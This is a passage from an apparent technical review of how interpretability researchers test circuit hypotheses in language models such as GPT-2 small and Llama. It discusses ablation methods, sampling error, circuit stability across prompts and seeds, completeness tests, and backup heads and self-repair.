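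This explains some of the disagreement between methods without treating any of them as mistaken. A remainder that appears only under zero ablation may reflect real computation that all the prompts share. This explanation doesn't account for the 0% score on athletes, since no sensible definition of that task requires the circuit to overcome evidence for the wrong sport.

### When the test prefers the worse circuit

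Researchers could still use the scores to choose between hypotheses if ablation added a similar amount of loss to each one. Geng and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by comparing circuits of equal size. They use "context distortion" to mean the changed conditions in which a circuit's components operate after an experimenter replaces the signals around them. A circuit might score well because it still works after the replacements, rather than because it captures what the model normally does.

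They gave each circuit two scores. The validation score, F, is the negative of the average KL divergence between the intact model's output and the circuit's, so higher is better. The second score, Q, is the share of the circuit's answers on separate test prompts that match the intact model's, even when the intact model is wrong. They calculated F under resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation, but always measured Q under resampling. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the circuit with the higher F has the lower Q.

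In one experiment, they made rival circuits by replacing between one component and 75% of the components in a known circuit. One task was Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year, and Q measures whether the year is late enough. F misranked 4.4% of the pairs under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation, which is no better than choosing at random. In the pairs misranked under zero ablation, the preferred circuit's Q was 25.5 points lower on average.

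Zero ablation wasn't always the worst choice. In comparisons between the published IOI circuit and its rivals, it misranked only 3.9% of the pairs, while mean ablation misranked 33.9%.

They then compared circuits found by four search algorithms on four tasks in pretrained models. Under resampling, F misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the algorithm. Many of the misranked pairs were close to ties, and the circuit that F ranked higher had a Q only 0.9 to 2.0 points lower on average. On a task with one answer per prompt, that is about three to six answers out of 300 (100 prompts, each with three sets of replacement activations).

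Q is also a problematic standard because it relies on resampling, so it too measures behaviour in a distorted context. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% shows that zero ablation and resampling rank circuits differently, but not by itself that resampling is right. By Miller and colleagues' argument, the two methods may amount to different tasks. When F also uses resampling, a difference between F and Q could come from measuring KL divergence in one and answer agreement in the other, or from the choice of prompts.

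The small models with known mechanisms provide better evidence against zero ablation because the researchers knew which circuit was right independently of Q. In one of these models, the known circuit agreed with the intact model on 99.9% of answers. Zero ablation still ranked a badly damaged version above it in 71.7% of comparisons, with an average difference in Q of 61 points. Resampling did so in 1.1%.

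To test whether context distortion was responsible, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals on connections outside the circuits, leaving the circuits themselves unchanged. In 96 cases, including 49 of the 50 that used resampling, some choice of restored signals made F rank the circuit with the higher Q first on both the validation and test prompts. So an activation taken from real text can still disrupt a circuit processing different text.

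The count of 96 doesn't apply to misrankings in general, because the researchers chose only pairs with a difference in Q of at least half a point and a misranking that persisted on the test prompts. They also tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair and counted the pair as a success if any set worked. If two circuits have nearly equal F scores, almost any disturbance might reverse their order, and the count doesn't measure how often similar restorations would overturn a correct ranking. Restored signals may also supply information that neither circuit could compute, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge.

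More tellingly, they could reverse 60 of the 100 by restoring only about 5% of the eligible groups of connections, typically the excluded inputs to a single component. These inputs might merely stabilise the circuit's operating conditions, or they might belong in the circuit. The experiment can't show which, so it doesn't settle whether the loss from excluding them is an artefact or reflects a missing part of the mechanism.

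### Choosing the least harmful replacement

Li and Janson's optimal ablation tries to reduce spoofing directly. Instead of choosing zero or the average, it searches for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between the model with the component fixed at a and the intact model

The search for the constant starts from the component's average and adjusts it by gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it can't carry information about any particular one.

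Optimal ablation uses the constant with the smallest expected loss. No other replacement that is independent of the current input, whether fixed or random, can give a lower expected loss. This is because its expected loss is an average of the losses from individual constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest value. Any additional loss under zero ablation, mean ablation or ordinary resampling must therefore come from something other than the missing information.

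On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, that extra loss was large. The table gives the loss under optimal ablation as a percentage of the loss under each other method. The first column of figures is the median over individual heads and MLP layers, and the second is for circuits with 1,000 connections.

| Replacement | Single component | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11% | not compared |
| Average over IOI prompts | 33% | 38% |
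| Value from another IOI prompt | 18% | 12% |
| Value from the same sentence with unrelated names | 89% | 68% |

Ordinary resampling does badly here because the other prompt has its own correct name, and the borrowed activation may promote that name. Taking the activation from the same sentence with three unrelated names does much better for single components. The proof doesn't cover that method, because the replacement depends on the current sentence, but the small difference suggests that a well-matched replacement avoids most of the spoofing. The circuit figures are harder to interpret. Li and Janson searched for the best circuit separately under each method, so part of the difference may come from the circuits rather than the replacements.

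Li and Janson also found that circuits researchers identified by hand score better relative to other circuits under optimal ablation. The best IOI circuit of the same size as the published one had only 29% lower loss. Under the other methods, their search found circuits that were smaller than the published one and still had 84–85% lower loss. They count this in favour of their method, because the published circuit rests on a detailed understanding of the model. That argument holds only if the published circuit is roughly right, which the test is partly supposed to establish.

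A low loss under optimal ablation shows that the model can perform the task without prompt-specific information from the ablated components, but not that it normally does. Li and Janson acknowledge that the fitted constants may bring out mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They think this unlikely for complex tasks, since keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity, but backup pathways make the possibility hard to dismiss.

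The constants can also improve the predictions in ways that have nothing to do with the circuit. On a set of prompts that all end with a name, the best constant for an ablated component may be one that makes names more likely in general. The circuit's score then includes the benefit of a step that the circuit doesn't perform. Miller and colleagues raised the same issue about mean ablation, and fitting the constants to the task makes it worse.

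Optimal ablation does not remove all spoofing either. If a component always carries strong and specific information, there may be no value that is neutral for later layers. The remaining loss then still overstates the effect of deleting the component.

### Could researchers retrain the rest of the model?

After Nanda's reply to Shlegeris, Greenblatt suggested another way to tell a wrong explanation from a clumsy ablation. Researchers could insert the explanation into the model and retrain everything else, or fit a linear function to the explanation's output. The surrounding network could then adapt to the unfamiliar activations. Greenblatt noted that this has its own difficulties. An obvious one is that the retrained network could learn the missing computation itself, which would improve the score even though the explanation was still incomplete.

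Li and Janson discuss the related approach of switching off random components throughout training, so that later layers learn to treat zero as an absence of information. Zero ablation would then measure deletion fairly accurately. But this produces a different model and encourages it to spread the same computation over many components, which makes it harder to explain. Optimal ablation leaves the model's weights unchanged and fits only constants, so it can't rebuild a computation that depends on the prompt.

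For the induction heads, the disagreement between Nanda and Shlegeris is still hard to settle. The score rose from 35% to 91% as Redwood's researchers revised the hypothesis while continuing to use resampling. That seems to favour Shlegeris, but each revision also protected more activations from being swapped, so any damage from the swaps would have shrunk too. A useful control would protect a similar number of activations chosen at random. If the score rose much less, that would be good evidence that the revisions had found real parts of the mechanism.

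## Does the remainder hold steady across prompts, samples and seeds?

Faithfulness and loss recovered are averages over a particular set of prompts, usually for one trained copy of a model. Researchers might get a different remainder, or even a different circuit, if they:

- drew a new sample of prompts from the same templates
- rephrased the prompts, for example by reversing the order of Mary and John
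- looked at individual prompts instead of the average
- trained another copy of the model from a different random starting point

Larger samples reduce the variation that comes from drawing new prompts. They don't help if a circuit works for one wording and fails for another, because that is a real difference in how well the hypothesis describes the model.

### How precise is a faithfulness score?

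Suppose a researcher tests a circuit on 100 prompts and it recovers 87% of the model's performance on average. The figures for individual prompts have a standard deviation of 0.35, or 35 percentage points. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts:

standard error = 0.35 / √100 = 0.035

95% interval = 87% ± (1.96 × 3.5 points), or about 87% ± 7 points

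The remainder is therefore 13 points, give or take 7. It is probably not zero, but a rival circuit that scored 82% on another 100 prompts might be just as good. With 10,000 prompts, the margin of error would shrink to less than a point. The standard deviation would still be about 35 points, because it measures how much the prompts differ from one another.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured this kind of error for 49 combinations of model and prompt type. They resampled each test set of 200 prompts twice, compared the same circuit's two scores, and repeated this 2,000 times. In the median case, 95% of the differences were smaller than 5.6 points (roughly ±4 points for a single score). This limit ranged from 1.3 points for arithmetic to 21.9 for entity binding, where the prompt lists the contents of several boxes and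 asks about one.

These intervals cover only new prompts of the same kinds, so if all the prompts share a template, the interval doesn't apply to other templates. Using ten templates helps, but perhaps less than the number of prompts suggests. If the ten templates' average scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval for templates in general is at least ±12 points, however many prompts the researcher draws from each.

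### Do new samples give the same circuit?

Researchers often compare two circuits by the Jaccard index of their connections:

Jaccard index = number of connections in both circuits / number of connections in at least one

The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no connections. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 72 of them have an index of 72/128, or 0.56. Two random circuits that each contain 5% of a model's connections would have an index of about 0.026.

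Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, used this index to study EAP-IG, a popular method for finding circuits automatically. EAP-IG scores each connection by multiplying the change in activation between a corrupted prompt and the original by the gradient of the performance measure, averaged over steps between the two prompts. The gradient is how strongly the measure responds to small changes in that activation. EAP-IG then averages the scores over the dataset and builds the circuit from the connections with the largest scores.

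They generated 100 datasets by bootstrap resampling, drawing prompts at random with replacement from the original dataset, and ran EAP-IG on each. The models were GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, and the tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement. On average, two circuits for the same model and task had a Jaccard index of 0.561. The circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different outputs, averaged 0.440.

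The results for individual models suggest that sampling noise does not explain the 0.440. GPT-2 small's circuits had an error of 0.11 on IOI and 0.08 on agreement, while the Llama circuits had errors between 0.66 and 0.80 on the same tasks. The Llama errors barely changed from one resample to the next, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.05, even though the circuits' connections kept changing.

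The Llama circuits were also tiny. In a related test of the instruction-tuned model, circuits had between 3 and 33 connections, depending on the settings. Replacing one connection in a circuit of seven lowers the Jaccard index to 0.75, so some of the apparent instability comes from the circuits' small size.

Some of the variation also comes from real differences between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues exactly measured the effect of ablating each connection in GPT-2 small, the effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its average. EAP, the simpler method on which EAP-IG builds, often gave estimates with a standard deviation larger than their average. Even if the standard deviation only equals the average, averaging over 100 prompts leaves a standard error of 10% of the average, so connections with similar scores near the cutoff can easily move in or out of the circuit.

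### A more stable way to score connections

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traced part of the instability to how EAP-IG combines gradients. EAP-IG moves in small steps from the corrupted prompt to the original, then multiplies the average gradient by the activation's total change. The paper's alternative, CEAP, also moves in small steps, but it multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change during that step and adds up the results.

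The difference matters when an activation changes most at a point where the output doesn't respond to it. Suppose a connection's activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three steps, and the gradients are 1, 0 and 1. The connection changes the output by 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or 0.67, which is the score CEAP gives it. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient of 0.67 by the total change of 1.67 and gets 1.11. Both methods correctly score a connection that changes the output by 1.00 at a steady rate, so EAP-IG would wrongly rank the first connection above it.

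Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a dataset of about 10,000 and compared the circuits that each scoring method found. They repeated this for several tasks and for four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Overall, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. But CEAP had no consistent advantage in faithfulness, so its circuits did not reliably leave a smaller remainder.

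Other experiments also found that a circuit's connections can vary more than its effects. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used circuits in the language model Gemma-2-2B to change its behaviour. Circuits from two samples of examples had a Jaccard index of 0.77 on one task and 0.58 on the other, but they changed the model's behaviour in nearly the same way. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studied how models represent whether something is alive, reports higher overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 across three runs with different prompts. The three circuits were equally faithful at a given size.

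### Does rephrasing the prompts change the circuit?

Wu and colleagues also found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts, which were written in many templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none between groups.

In one case they swapped the circuits for two prompts from different templates, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". The circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb form 12 points more probability than the wrong form. With the first prompt's circuit, the wrong form was 22 points ahead. The reverse swap did much less damage, preserving about 73% of the full model's preference.

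Low overlap alone would be weaker evidence, because two different circuits can both reproduce a model's performance on the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this "circuit non-uniqueness". For example, in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, using tokens that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits looked specialised for common or rare tokens, but connections found with one set of tokens also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the token sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

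They checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to use two separate rules. The tests correctly showed that the circuits for those rules differed in function as well as structure. So researchers who find two different circuits should try each one on the other's prompts before concluding that the model uses two mechanisms.

### Could training force a model to use one circuit?

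Wu and colleagues considered whether a model with very few active weights might have to use the same circuit for every template. They tested models trained on Python code, some of which had most of their weights set to zero. The two tasks were closing a string with the matching kind of quotation mark and predicting what follows "else" or "elif". The table shows the average Jaccard index between circuits for prompts from different templates, where each circuit contains about 5% of the model's connections.

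| Model | Quotation marks | "Else" and "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 3.7 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 million nonzero weights | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The dense model and the sparse model with 3.7 million nonzero weights have similar losses, so they make the fairest comparison. Circuits for different templates overlapped no more in the sparse model than in the dense one. Among the sparse models, those with fewer nonzero weights had more overlap between templates, but also more overlap between tasks. The sparsest models may therefore be reusing the same few components for unrelated purposes rather than using one algorithm for all the templates.

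### How well do circuits transfer between versions of a task?

Rai and colleagues ran a larger version of the cross-test that is needed when circuits overlap little. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of items. They found a circuit for each variant, keeping 5% of the model's connections each time, and tested it on related variants. A circuit failed on a related variant if it scored lower than that variant's own circuit by more than the test-set noise described above.

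Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. These are some of the scores:

| Model and task | Circuit found on | Tested on | Borrowed circuit | Own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | Names | Letters ("Person X") | 56% | 83% |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | Letters ("Person X") | Names | 60% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, entity binding | First box | Eighth box | 27% | 93% |
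| Qwen2.5-7B, entity binding | Eighth box | First box | 122% | 80% |
| GPT-2 small, repeated sequences | 2-token patterns | 4-token patterns | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-2 small, repeated sequences | 4-token patterns | 2-token patterns | 71% | 70% |

Of the 272 transfers, 100 failed. If the circuits had been equally good, chance variation in the test prompts would explain only about seven of those failures. But the noise threshold doesn't include variation from the sample used to discover each circuit, and some circuits were poor. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on three-box prompts scored only 41% on those same prompts, while the circuit found on two-box prompts scored 82% on them. A poor circuit will fail on many variants, which can look like one-way transfer even if the model uses the same mechanism throughout.

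The overlaps are also a reason for caution about the one-way results. Pairs that transferred in one direction had a median Jaccard index of 0.55, and pairs that transferred in both had 0.54. Circuits from two halves of the same variant's data scored 0.58, so a new sample from the same variant would produce most of the difference in connections.

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms, and their median overlap was lower, at 0.45. But one of these failures depends on how a good score is defined. On prompts about the third box, the eighth-box circuit scored 96% and the variant's own circuit scored 108%. Rai and colleagues count this as a failure, although the eighth-box circuit came closer to the full model's performance. The failures between names and letters are more convincing, since they occurred in both directions in all three models.

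### One circuit per task, or one per group of prompts?

An average can hide differences like these. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using an equal mixture of arithmetic and entity-binding prompts. That circuit scored 92% on arithmetic and 70% on entity binding, even though a circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −17% on entity binding. A researcher who saw only the first two scores might think one mechanism handled both tasks.

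In response, they compute the connection scores for each prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores, and find a circuit for each cluster. When they mixed prompts from different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task.

Within a single task, the results were less clear. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, nearly all the prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant. In four of those pairs, different circuits clearly covered different variants, while random groups produced such a boundary in two. For the other pairs, clustering did not consistently beat random groups. The researchers had to set the number of groups within each task, because the automatic rule typically split two or three variants into about ten groups.

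Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that because people can phrase a task in countless ways, a comprehensive circuit for it may be unattainable, and changing a known circuit may not reliably change the model's behaviour on unfamiliar wording. The second point seems right, and grouping prompts doesn't solve the problem, because Rai and colleagues describe circuits for groups in an existing dataset but leave open how to assign new prompts to a group.

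Even if the number of templates is unlimited, a short list of circuits might cover a great many of them. Wu and colleagues' agreement templates fell into only two groups in GPT-2 small. Greater-Than looks harder, because they found gradual change between its templates instead of separate groups. They also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit, which is close to what the clustering method tries to find. Whether those groups follow recognisable rules is a separate question about how the model computes its answers.

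### Why do individual prompts get such extreme scores?

Even within one template, faithfulness can vary enormously. Wu and colleagues measure the error on each prompt as follows, where an effect is the change in the performance measure between the corrupted prompt and the original:

unfaithfulness = |1 − (circuit's effect / full model's effect)|

Most prompts in one agreement template had low unfaithfulness, but one scored as high as 20. That prompt scored 0.27 with a circuit of 31 connections and around 80 with a larger one. The full model's effect on it was close to zero, so even a small gap produced a huge ratio. In general, the prompts with the worst ratios had some of the smallest absolute gaps, so Wu and colleagues call the variation "largely benign".

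They also found that a real difference between prompts contributes to the pattern. When the model's effect is weak, minor connections account for a larger share of it than when it is strong, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out proportionally more.

A small denominator can also change the overall score, depending on how researchers average. Suppose that a circuit gives these logit differences on two IOI prompts:

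| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Gap | Circuit / full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 90% |
| B | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −100% |

There are two natural ways to combine them:

ratio of means = (3.6 − 0.2) / (4.0 + 0.2) = 81%

mean of ratios = (90% − 100%) / 2 = −5%

Wu and colleagues prefer the ratio of means because prompts on which the model has little effect can't dominate it. It also matches how discovery methods average scores over prompts. The mean of ratios isn't always lower. It was higher in Miller and colleagues' retest of the IOI circuit.

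The ratio of means is a better default, but the 81% figure doesn't show that the circuit prefers the wrong name on prompt B. The gap is small, yet it changes the answer, which matters whichever denominator is used. Researchers should therefore also report how often the circuit and the full model choose the same name.

### Earlier work on worst cases and significance tests

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked beyond averages by searching for prompts on which published circuits did worst. They used KL divergence, which isn't divided by the model's effect, so near-zero effects can't explain their results. They tested each circuit on 1,000 prompts, pairing every prompt with each of 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activations.

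The IOI circuit's KL divergence averaged 5.15 and peaked at 14.64. Its worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suggest that romantic contexts activate components outside the circuit. The Greater-Than circuit did better, with an average of 2.09 and a maximum of 5.31, and its top answer matched the full model's in each of its ten worst cases.

Some of the failures seem to come from the replacement activations. In seven of the ten worst cases for the docstring circuit, these came from the same prompt, which contained an argument called "file". The circuit then tended to predict "file", although that word was not in the original prompt. This looks like the false information that resampling can insert, so missing parts of the circuit probably don't account for the whole worst-case remainder.

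Small samples can miss rare failures. If a circuit fails on one prompt in 1,000, a test of 100 prompts has about a 10% chance of including a failure. It takes 59 independent prompts to be 95% sure of including at least one from the worst 5%.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposed strict statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's performance, contains everything important to the task, and is as small as possible. A more flexible version tests whether the data rule out a null hypothesis such as "the circuit is less faithful than 90% of random circuits". According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, many published circuits fail the strict tests. The flexible test is much easier to pass, since a circuit can be more faithful than nearly all random circuits and still leave a large remainder.

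### What would change in a retrained model?

A seed is the number that starts a random process, and when papers on circuits report results "across seeds", that process is usually the search for a circuit rather than the training of the model. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a Jaccard index above 0.95 across 40 seeds, even for the least stable of 100 image categories. Those seeds controlled which parts of the data the method randomly deleted during its search. The seeds in *CircuitSteer* controlled the choice of examples. Both experiments used the same model throughout.

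These results show that a procedure can be repeatable, but not that a copy of the model trained with a different seed would have the same circuit or leave the same remainder. Earlier research that Bayat Makou and colleagues cite found consistent IOI circuits in Pythia models of different sizes. That is encouraging, but it does not measure how much the remainder varies between copies of one model. Testing this would require training several copies with different seeds, using the same prompts and ablations on each, and comparing the remainder's variation between copies with the sampling error within each.

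### How much of the remainder is sampling error?

For a score based on 100 or 200 prompts, sampling error is often around four to seven points in either direction. A three-point difference between two circuits therefore usually means little, unless the researcher tested both on the same prompts and the difference was consistent. The gaps of 27 points between names and letters and 66 points between the first and eighth boxes are far too large to be sampling error.

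Sampling error is also a poor explanation for why so many circuits fall short of the full model, because it is about as likely to raise a score as to lower it. Llama's circuit errors of 0.66 to 0.80 stayed nearly constant across resamples. Sampling and discovery noise explain much more of the disagreement about which connections belong in a circuit.

A precise average can hide differences between inputs. A remainder of 13 points might be the average of 5 points on one template and 21 on another, with equal numbers of prompts from each. Testing more prompts would narrow the interval around 13 without revealing either figure, so researchers need to report the remainder separately for each template.

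## How much do backup pathways contribute?

A network may have two routes to the same answer. If a circuit hypothesis includes only one, how much loss it leaves unexplained depends on how the network combines the two.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish OR, AND and additive arrangements. They build each one from a tiny transformer in which two attention heads feed a single output. In the OR version either head is enough, in the AND version the output needs both, and in the additive version the two contributions sum. The outputs are:

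| Arrangement | Both heads | First head only | Second head only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher's circuit contains only the first head, so the test ablates the second. In the OR version, the output stays at 1 and nothing is left unexplained, although the hypothesis misses half of the mechanism. In the additive version, the output falls from 2.5 to 1, which leaves 60% unexplained. In the AND version, the output falls to 0, which leaves all of it unexplained.

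### The completeness test

Wang and colleagues introduced a test called completeness to catch the omission that faithfulness misses in the OR version. It asks whether the circuit still behaves like the full model after the same parts are removed from both:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

M is the full model, C is the circuit, and K is any set of components in the circuit. F is performance, which for the IOI task is the average logit difference. A circuit is complete if its incompleteness is small for every K. When K is empty, the formula gives the ordinary faithfulness gap.

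In the OR version, let K be the first head. Removing K leaves nothing in the circuit, so it outputs 0, while the full model still outputs 1. The incompleteness is therefore 1. In the additive version, the gap is 1.5 whether or not K includes the first head, so this test adds no information beyond faithfulness.

A dormant backup may not show up in the unexplained loss, because a faithfulness test leaves the circuit's main route running. While that route works, the backup contributes nothing, so ablating it doesn't increase the loss.

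Checking every subset K is impractical, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and a greedy search for the worst cases. Their circuit did well on the first two, but the greedy search found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody has clearly explained why they are so damaging.

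"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the negative name movers, the heads that lower the correct name's score. Its logit difference was within about 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. But knocking out random sets or whole classes of heads quickly showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

This comparison doesn't isolate the backup heads' contribution, because leaving out the negative heads raises the score and may have offset the effect of leaving out the backup heads. But the 26-head circuit includes the backup heads and still falls short by 0.46, so omitting them can't explain that gap.

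### OR arrangements in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues used two searches to look for the three arrangements among GPT-2 small's connections on the IOI task. The first started from a normal run and corrupted connections, which misses some or all of an OR arrangement because the other route still works. The second started from a corrupted run and restored connections, which misses some or all of an AND arrangement. They classed a connection as AND if only the first search found it, as OR if only the second did, and as additive if both did.

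They then cut one connection in each pair feeding the same component. The pair's effect on the output, measured by KL divergence, barely changed for OR pairs (0.28 to 0.27), roughly halved for additive pairs (0.65 to between 0.32 and 0.36), and fell almost to zero for AND pairs (0.50 to between 0.02 and 0.04). This pattern is partly guaranteed, because they had sorted the pairs using the output's response to cutting and restoring connections. The size of each group also depends on the search method, so these results don't show how common backups are.

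The OR connections do look like backups, though. Nearly all the OR connections into a given component came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND connections usually joined heads with different functions.

Additive arrangements had the largest effect on the output in all the tasks studied. If that holds more widely, most of what a circuit leaves out should immediately affect its faithfulness score.

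Using both searches together also gave more complete circuits. Chen and colleagues measured completeness by deleting the circuit from the model and checking how much of the behaviour was left. If the circuit omits backups, the model should still do fairly well without it. With a greedy search method called ACDC and circuits of 2,000 connections, the model's IOI accuracy after deletion was 34% when only the first search was used to find the circuit and 24% when both were. Faithfulness was about the same either way, so a circuit can evidently gain missing backups without much change in its ordinary remainder.

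### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues discovered the backups by accident. They ablated all three name mover heads at once to check for missed copies, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads were now writing the correct name to the output. They picked the eight with the largest direct influence after the ablation and named them backup name movers. Four of these closely resembled ordinary name movers, but two attended equally to both names, and the other two favoured the repeated name. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favours models that can work with parts missing.

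In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation after ablating whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, and called it the Hydra effect. They traced part of it to late MLP layers that normally erase some of what earlier layers write, and that erase less when an earlier layer writes less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether this happens on ordinary text when only one head is missing. They replaced individual heads' outputs in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models with outputs from unrelated text. A head's direct effect is the amount that its output adds straight to the correct token's logit, without passing through later components. They defined self-repair as:

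self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Ablating a helpful head sometimes raised the correct token's logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation, and identified two contributors.

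One is layer normalisation. Ablating a head usually shrinks the residual stream, and the rescaling then amplifies everything left in it. If the model divides the stream by S before the ablation and by S′ after it, then for a head with no later components to influence:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling cancels more than half of the lost direct effect, even though no other component behaves differently.

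They call the other mechanism anti-erasure. For example, if a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. They found that a handful of neurons often produced much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the most active neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt.

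Neither mechanism requires a spare copy of the ablated head, so calling every case of self-repair a backup overstates how much redundancy a model has.

### Finding backups by removing what they back up

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, re-examined the IOI heads with a method designed to find backups. On their prompts, GPT-2 small's logit difference was 2.57, and ablating the three name movers reduced it by only 0.28. Ablating the eight backup heads as well reduced it by 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects.

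The first result implies that a hypothesis treating only the three name movers as irrelevant would still achieve 2.29 of the original 2.57, a faithfulness score of 89%. In this case the backups make the remainder smaller and hide a serious mistake about how the intact model works.

To measure how much damage the backups had hidden, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers while holding the eight backup heads at their original outputs. This increased the damage by 0.57, to 0.85. The ordinary ablation, which let these heads respond, had therefore caused only about a third as much damage.

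Their method gives every other head a score for how much more it matters once the name movers are gone:

score = size of the head's effect with the name movers ablated − size of its effect in the intact model

The effect of ablating a head is the resulting change in the model's logits. Its size is the variance of that change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its original probability, averaged over prompts. For example, suppose the model gives two names a probability of 0.5 each. If ablating the head in the intact model changes one name's logit by 0.2, the size is 0.25 × 0.2², or 0.01. If ablating it after the name movers are gone changes that logit by 1.0, the size is 0.25, and the head's score is the difference, 0.24. A head that changes the logit by 1.0 in both conditions scores zero, even if it is important.

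**Why the intact model may not reveal a backup.** Gong and colleagues prove that measuring heads one at a time in the intact model can be insufficient. Their proof uses a toy model with a main path q, a backup b and an irrelevant component n:

output = q + (1 − q) × b

All three start with a value of 1. While q is 1, the term containing b is multiplied by zero, so neither ablating b nor nudging it slightly changes the output. The same is true of n, which isn't in the formula. Since b and n have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, no score based on those measurements can separate them. Once q is 0, the output depends entirely on b.

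This proves that such cases are possible, but real backups may differ. The IOI backups aren't fully dormant. They directly add 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model, and 1.68 when the name movers are removed. The loss from holding the backups fixed is also 0.57, but this is a coincidence.

Gong and colleagues measured how well their scores picked out the eight known backups from the 141 remaining heads. They used the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup scores higher than a randomly chosen other head. Guessing would give 0.5. Their method reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. The AUC was only about 0.40 when they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depended on losing the original three heads.

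The comparison somewhat favours their method because it repeats the ablation that Wang and colleagues used to choose the eight backups. They ablated the name movers and looked for heads that became influential. The freezing test is more independent of how the backups were chosen. Holding the method's own top eight heads at their original outputs worsened performance by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the known backups, which suggests that the published list is missing some heads.

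They also added these eight heads to a circuit that lacked backups and ran a completeness test in which K was the set of name movers:

| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.47 |
| With eight random heads | 0.50 |
| With the known backups (the published circuit) | 0.30 |
| With the method's top eight | 0.24 |
| With the eight most influential heads after the ablation | 0.18 |

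The method halved the gap, but choosing the heads with the largest effects after the ablation reduced it more. Those heads matched the backups poorly in other tests, so a low incompleteness score for a single K doesn't show that a circuit contains the right components. The known backups also don't account for the whole gap, since 0.30 remains after adding them.

There is less evidence beyond IOI. Across 12 tests covering four types of head, the scores correlated with measured repair in the expected direction 11 times, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. On induction in eight other models, the selected heads always improved a circuit more than random heads did, and they improved it more than the next most obvious induction heads did in five of the eight.

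### Reserves or counterweights?

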